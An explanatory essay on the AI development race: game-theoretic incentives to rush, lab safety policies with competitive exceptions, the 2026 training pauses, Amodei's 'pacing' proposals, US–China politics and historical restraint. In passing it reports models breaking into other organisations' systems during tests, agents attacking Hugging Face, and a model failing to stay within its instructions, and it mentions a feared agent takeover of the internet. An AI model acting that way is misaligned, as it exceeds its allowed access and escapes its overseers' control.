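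If *D* is below about 440, both firms rush, although both would do better if both were careful. If *D* is above 4,400, neither rushes. In between, each firm wants to do whatever the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to be careful. If *D* is 1,000, for example, a firm should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that its rival will be.

Now suppose that *D* is 1,000 and one firm thinks fast winners cause a catastrophe only 3% of the time. By its own estimate, that firm should rush even if its rival is careful. The other firm still believes the figure is 10% and would much prefer that both were careful, but it does better by rushing if it expects its rival to rush. Inspectors could reassure each firm that its rival was being careful, but the firms would also have to agree on how dangerous rushing is.

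### Promises with exceptions

In February 2025, safety staff at Anthropic warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a slight delay that Amodei described as painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

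Anthropic and OpenAI both had written policies on when they would hold a model back, and later added exceptions for competition. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

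These exceptions are reasonable for a firm in the middle range of the two-firm example, where being careful alone makes little difference to the danger. But they make it harder for rivals to trust that the firm will be careful. If every company reserves the right to relax its precautions when another does, the least cautious company strongly influences how cautious the rest are.

### The pauses of 2026

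Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

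These pauses show that companies in a race will sometimes stop. But they came after something had gone wrong, when stopping also helped the companies repair faults and protect their reputations. They are weaker evidence of whether a company would stop because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

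Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and he wanted those countries' governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He admitted that agreements between companies would be legally difficult. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so a joint slowdown could look like a cartel.

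OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and said companies could start without new laws or an exemption from the competition rules. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Like Amodei, he said pacing did not mean stopping.

### Six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a federal law and announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. The best known is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because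 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, but smaller research projects continued (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). The company also promised not to use any new model to make its AI more capable for 14 days after training it. Amodei suggested that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

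Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) how much delay these measures would cause. Under his group's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day waiting period, if a company observed it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

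Six weeks can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic but do little for everyone else. Amodei judged the sacrifice against the narrow gap between competitors, whereas Lifland judged its effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Progress was also very fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as quickly as the year before, largely because AI was helping.

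Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which it had first sold to the public on 19 November, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This gives no support to the idea that investors immediately punish a company for holding back, but one day's trading is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price and the cost of a delay would show up only later.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied for the company a few hours later with *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. They also described the problem of trust from the two-firm example, complaining that OpenAI was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating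 according to comparable standards" and that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI began to publish its own figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal names nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Publishing such figures may also encourage risk-taking, since teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Outside evaluators would report on a company's precautions rather than its lead, so they should be less likely to have this effect.

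Amodei hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. For example, he says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in it. But he admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and considers its idea of safety far too modest.

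### Whether safety talk protects the leaders

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve "regulatory capture", which means shaping an industry's rules to suit oneself. Andrew Ng had made a similar charge against large technology companies in 2023. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that the staff are sincere but thinks that by building AI they make it seem acceptable for anyone to do so.

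Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic in some ways. He wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs without permission (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Both would hold back companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's products. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists publicly promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied to the critics that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument about AI is taking place in public.

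Whether a company accepts rules that would restrict its own work is a better test than whether it is sincere. OpenAI's record is mixed. In 2024 it lobbied California's governor to veto SB 1047, a state bill that would have required outside audits and incident reports, and he vetoed it. Two years later OpenAI proposed similar measures, as Salvaggio (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*. He allows that the company may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state rather than the federal government making the rules. Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because no other company had to do the same.

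### From Bletchley to the White House accord

Governments began by discussing the danger together. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

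By the Paris summit of February 2025, the host and many guests were more interested in investment than in safety. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, though China signed it. None of the three summits produced binding limits.

Trump's plan for AI, published that July, was titled "Winning the Race". In September 2026 he rejected Amodei's call to slow down, arguing that the United States had to keep its advantage over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead and that companies could regulate themselves.

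In practice, the administration was less consistent. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had shown an alarming ability to attack computer systems. The writer Sebastian Mallaby said on a podcast that as late as March, nobody in the administration would have believed it would soon try to hold back an American model for safety reasons. ChinaTalk's *Jordan talks AI with Sebastian Mallaby on his show 'The Spillover'* adds that no similar change had yet happened in China. Washington also briefly cut off all foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models (Thorbecke, 2026, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*).

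On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could help a little if the auditors' findings let each company see what the others were doing, but it does not limit how fast they may develop AI. In polls that month, most Americans said AI was developing too fast.

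### China's response

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. The status of this arrangement was unclear two months later. According to Free Press Journal, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, do not seem to have discussed it further at a summit in Shenzhen in November.

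The same article describes a forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese experts rejected the calls to slow down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who runs a government-linked institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Other Chinese commentators described the proposal as an attempt to contain their country. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua from the *Global Times*: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Sputnik and the *Global Times* belong to governments that are rivals of the United States, so they probably chose experts who would say this. But these critics could point to Amodei's essay, which proposed both slowing down and restricting China's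 chips.

Gao and Gong accepted some limits. Gao would restrict systems that might rewrite their own goals, and Gong wanted compulsory incident reporting, with both countries using the same definition of an AI accident. Amodei also wants companies to disclose serious incidents, and his proposed speed limit targets AI that builds its own successors, which is close to what Gao fears. Officials could therefore start with incident reporting and self-improving systems without first agreeing on how fast AI should advance.

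### If the United States slowed down

The usual American argument is that China would keep going and take the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The argument assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, questioned that assumption. Chinese models have been about seven months behind the best public American models, and perhaps nine months behind the best unreleased ones. But American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies recover about half of that by distilling American models. They can also buy training data more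 cheaply after a few months and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

The effect depends on how the United States slows down. If companies kept developing models but released them six months later, Chinese companies would also get access to them six months later, so the true gap might not shrink. This would give people more time to test models before the public used them, but it would not slow progress inside American companies. Limiting companies' computing power would slow that progress, but it would also reduce the American lead. If 16 times the computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, giving up half of that computing power would shorten the lead by only about three months.

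The weakest part of this analysis is its estimate of how much Chinese companies copy. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, denies that the gains in one of its models came from distillation, and Thorbecke cites a researcher who thinks fears of systematic copying are probably overblown. If Chinese companies rely less on American models than ChinaTalk believes, an American slowdown would affect them less. On the other hand, Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, thinks copying can close the gap, though he has banned his own AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks it is unlikely to put them ahead (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*).

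American chip controls have also become stricter. Chinese companies had been getting nearly a quarter of their computing power by renting it from data centres abroad, and another fifth from smuggled chips (Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the company's main releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart without any overseas computing power. Chips from the Chinese company Huawei may fill part of the gap by 2027.

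In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the hostility between the teams. Chip controls probably increase both the lead and the hostility. A longer lead gives American companies more room to be careful, but that helps only if they use it. Chinese leaders who see the controls as hostile may be less willing to cooperate later.

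ChinaTalk's figures support a slowdown of some months but not a halt of several years, since China would eventually catch up even without anything to copy. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, so he wants the United States to pause immediately and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would want the United States to resume as slowly as it could without losing. The Chinese experts' comments suggest an agreement would be difficult, but the experts were responding to American essays, and nobody has yet made China a formal offer to slow down on equal terms.

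Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts rather than demonstrates that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A slightly better model does not win a war without factories, energy and allies. If AI became powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, Bauschard asks, why assume that the United States would still control it? If the main danger is losing control of AI, it matters less which country builds it first.

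### How often people have held back

In her December 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, used history to challenge the belief that nobody can stop a useful technology. Her examples of technologies that people have restricted or abandoned include nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for about three decades, although the infection kills roughly 500,000 people a year. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common restraint is, because technologies that nobody builds leave little to remember.

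These examples show that valuable technologies can go undeveloped for decades. But most of Grace's examples, such as the strep vaccine, did not involve a state that hoped to gain power over its rivals.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for keeping dangerous AI away from newcomers than for slowing down the United States and China. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although many more could build them. Some countries without them rely on American protection, and nearly all have accepted inspections under the treaty. However, the countries that already had nuclear weapons kept building more for decades.

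The Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in secret after the United States gave them up, so the prediction "If we stop, they will not" would have been correct. But the United States lost little by stopping. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose far more, because companies, hospitals and armies all want to use it. This precedent therefore supports unilateral restraint only for the most dangerous kinds of AI that have few other uses.

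An agreement to slow AI would be harder to monitor from a distance than the 1963 test ban. Training the largest AI models takes huge data centres that satellites can photograph and chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would need to get inside the data centres to tell whether a company was training a new model or running an old one.
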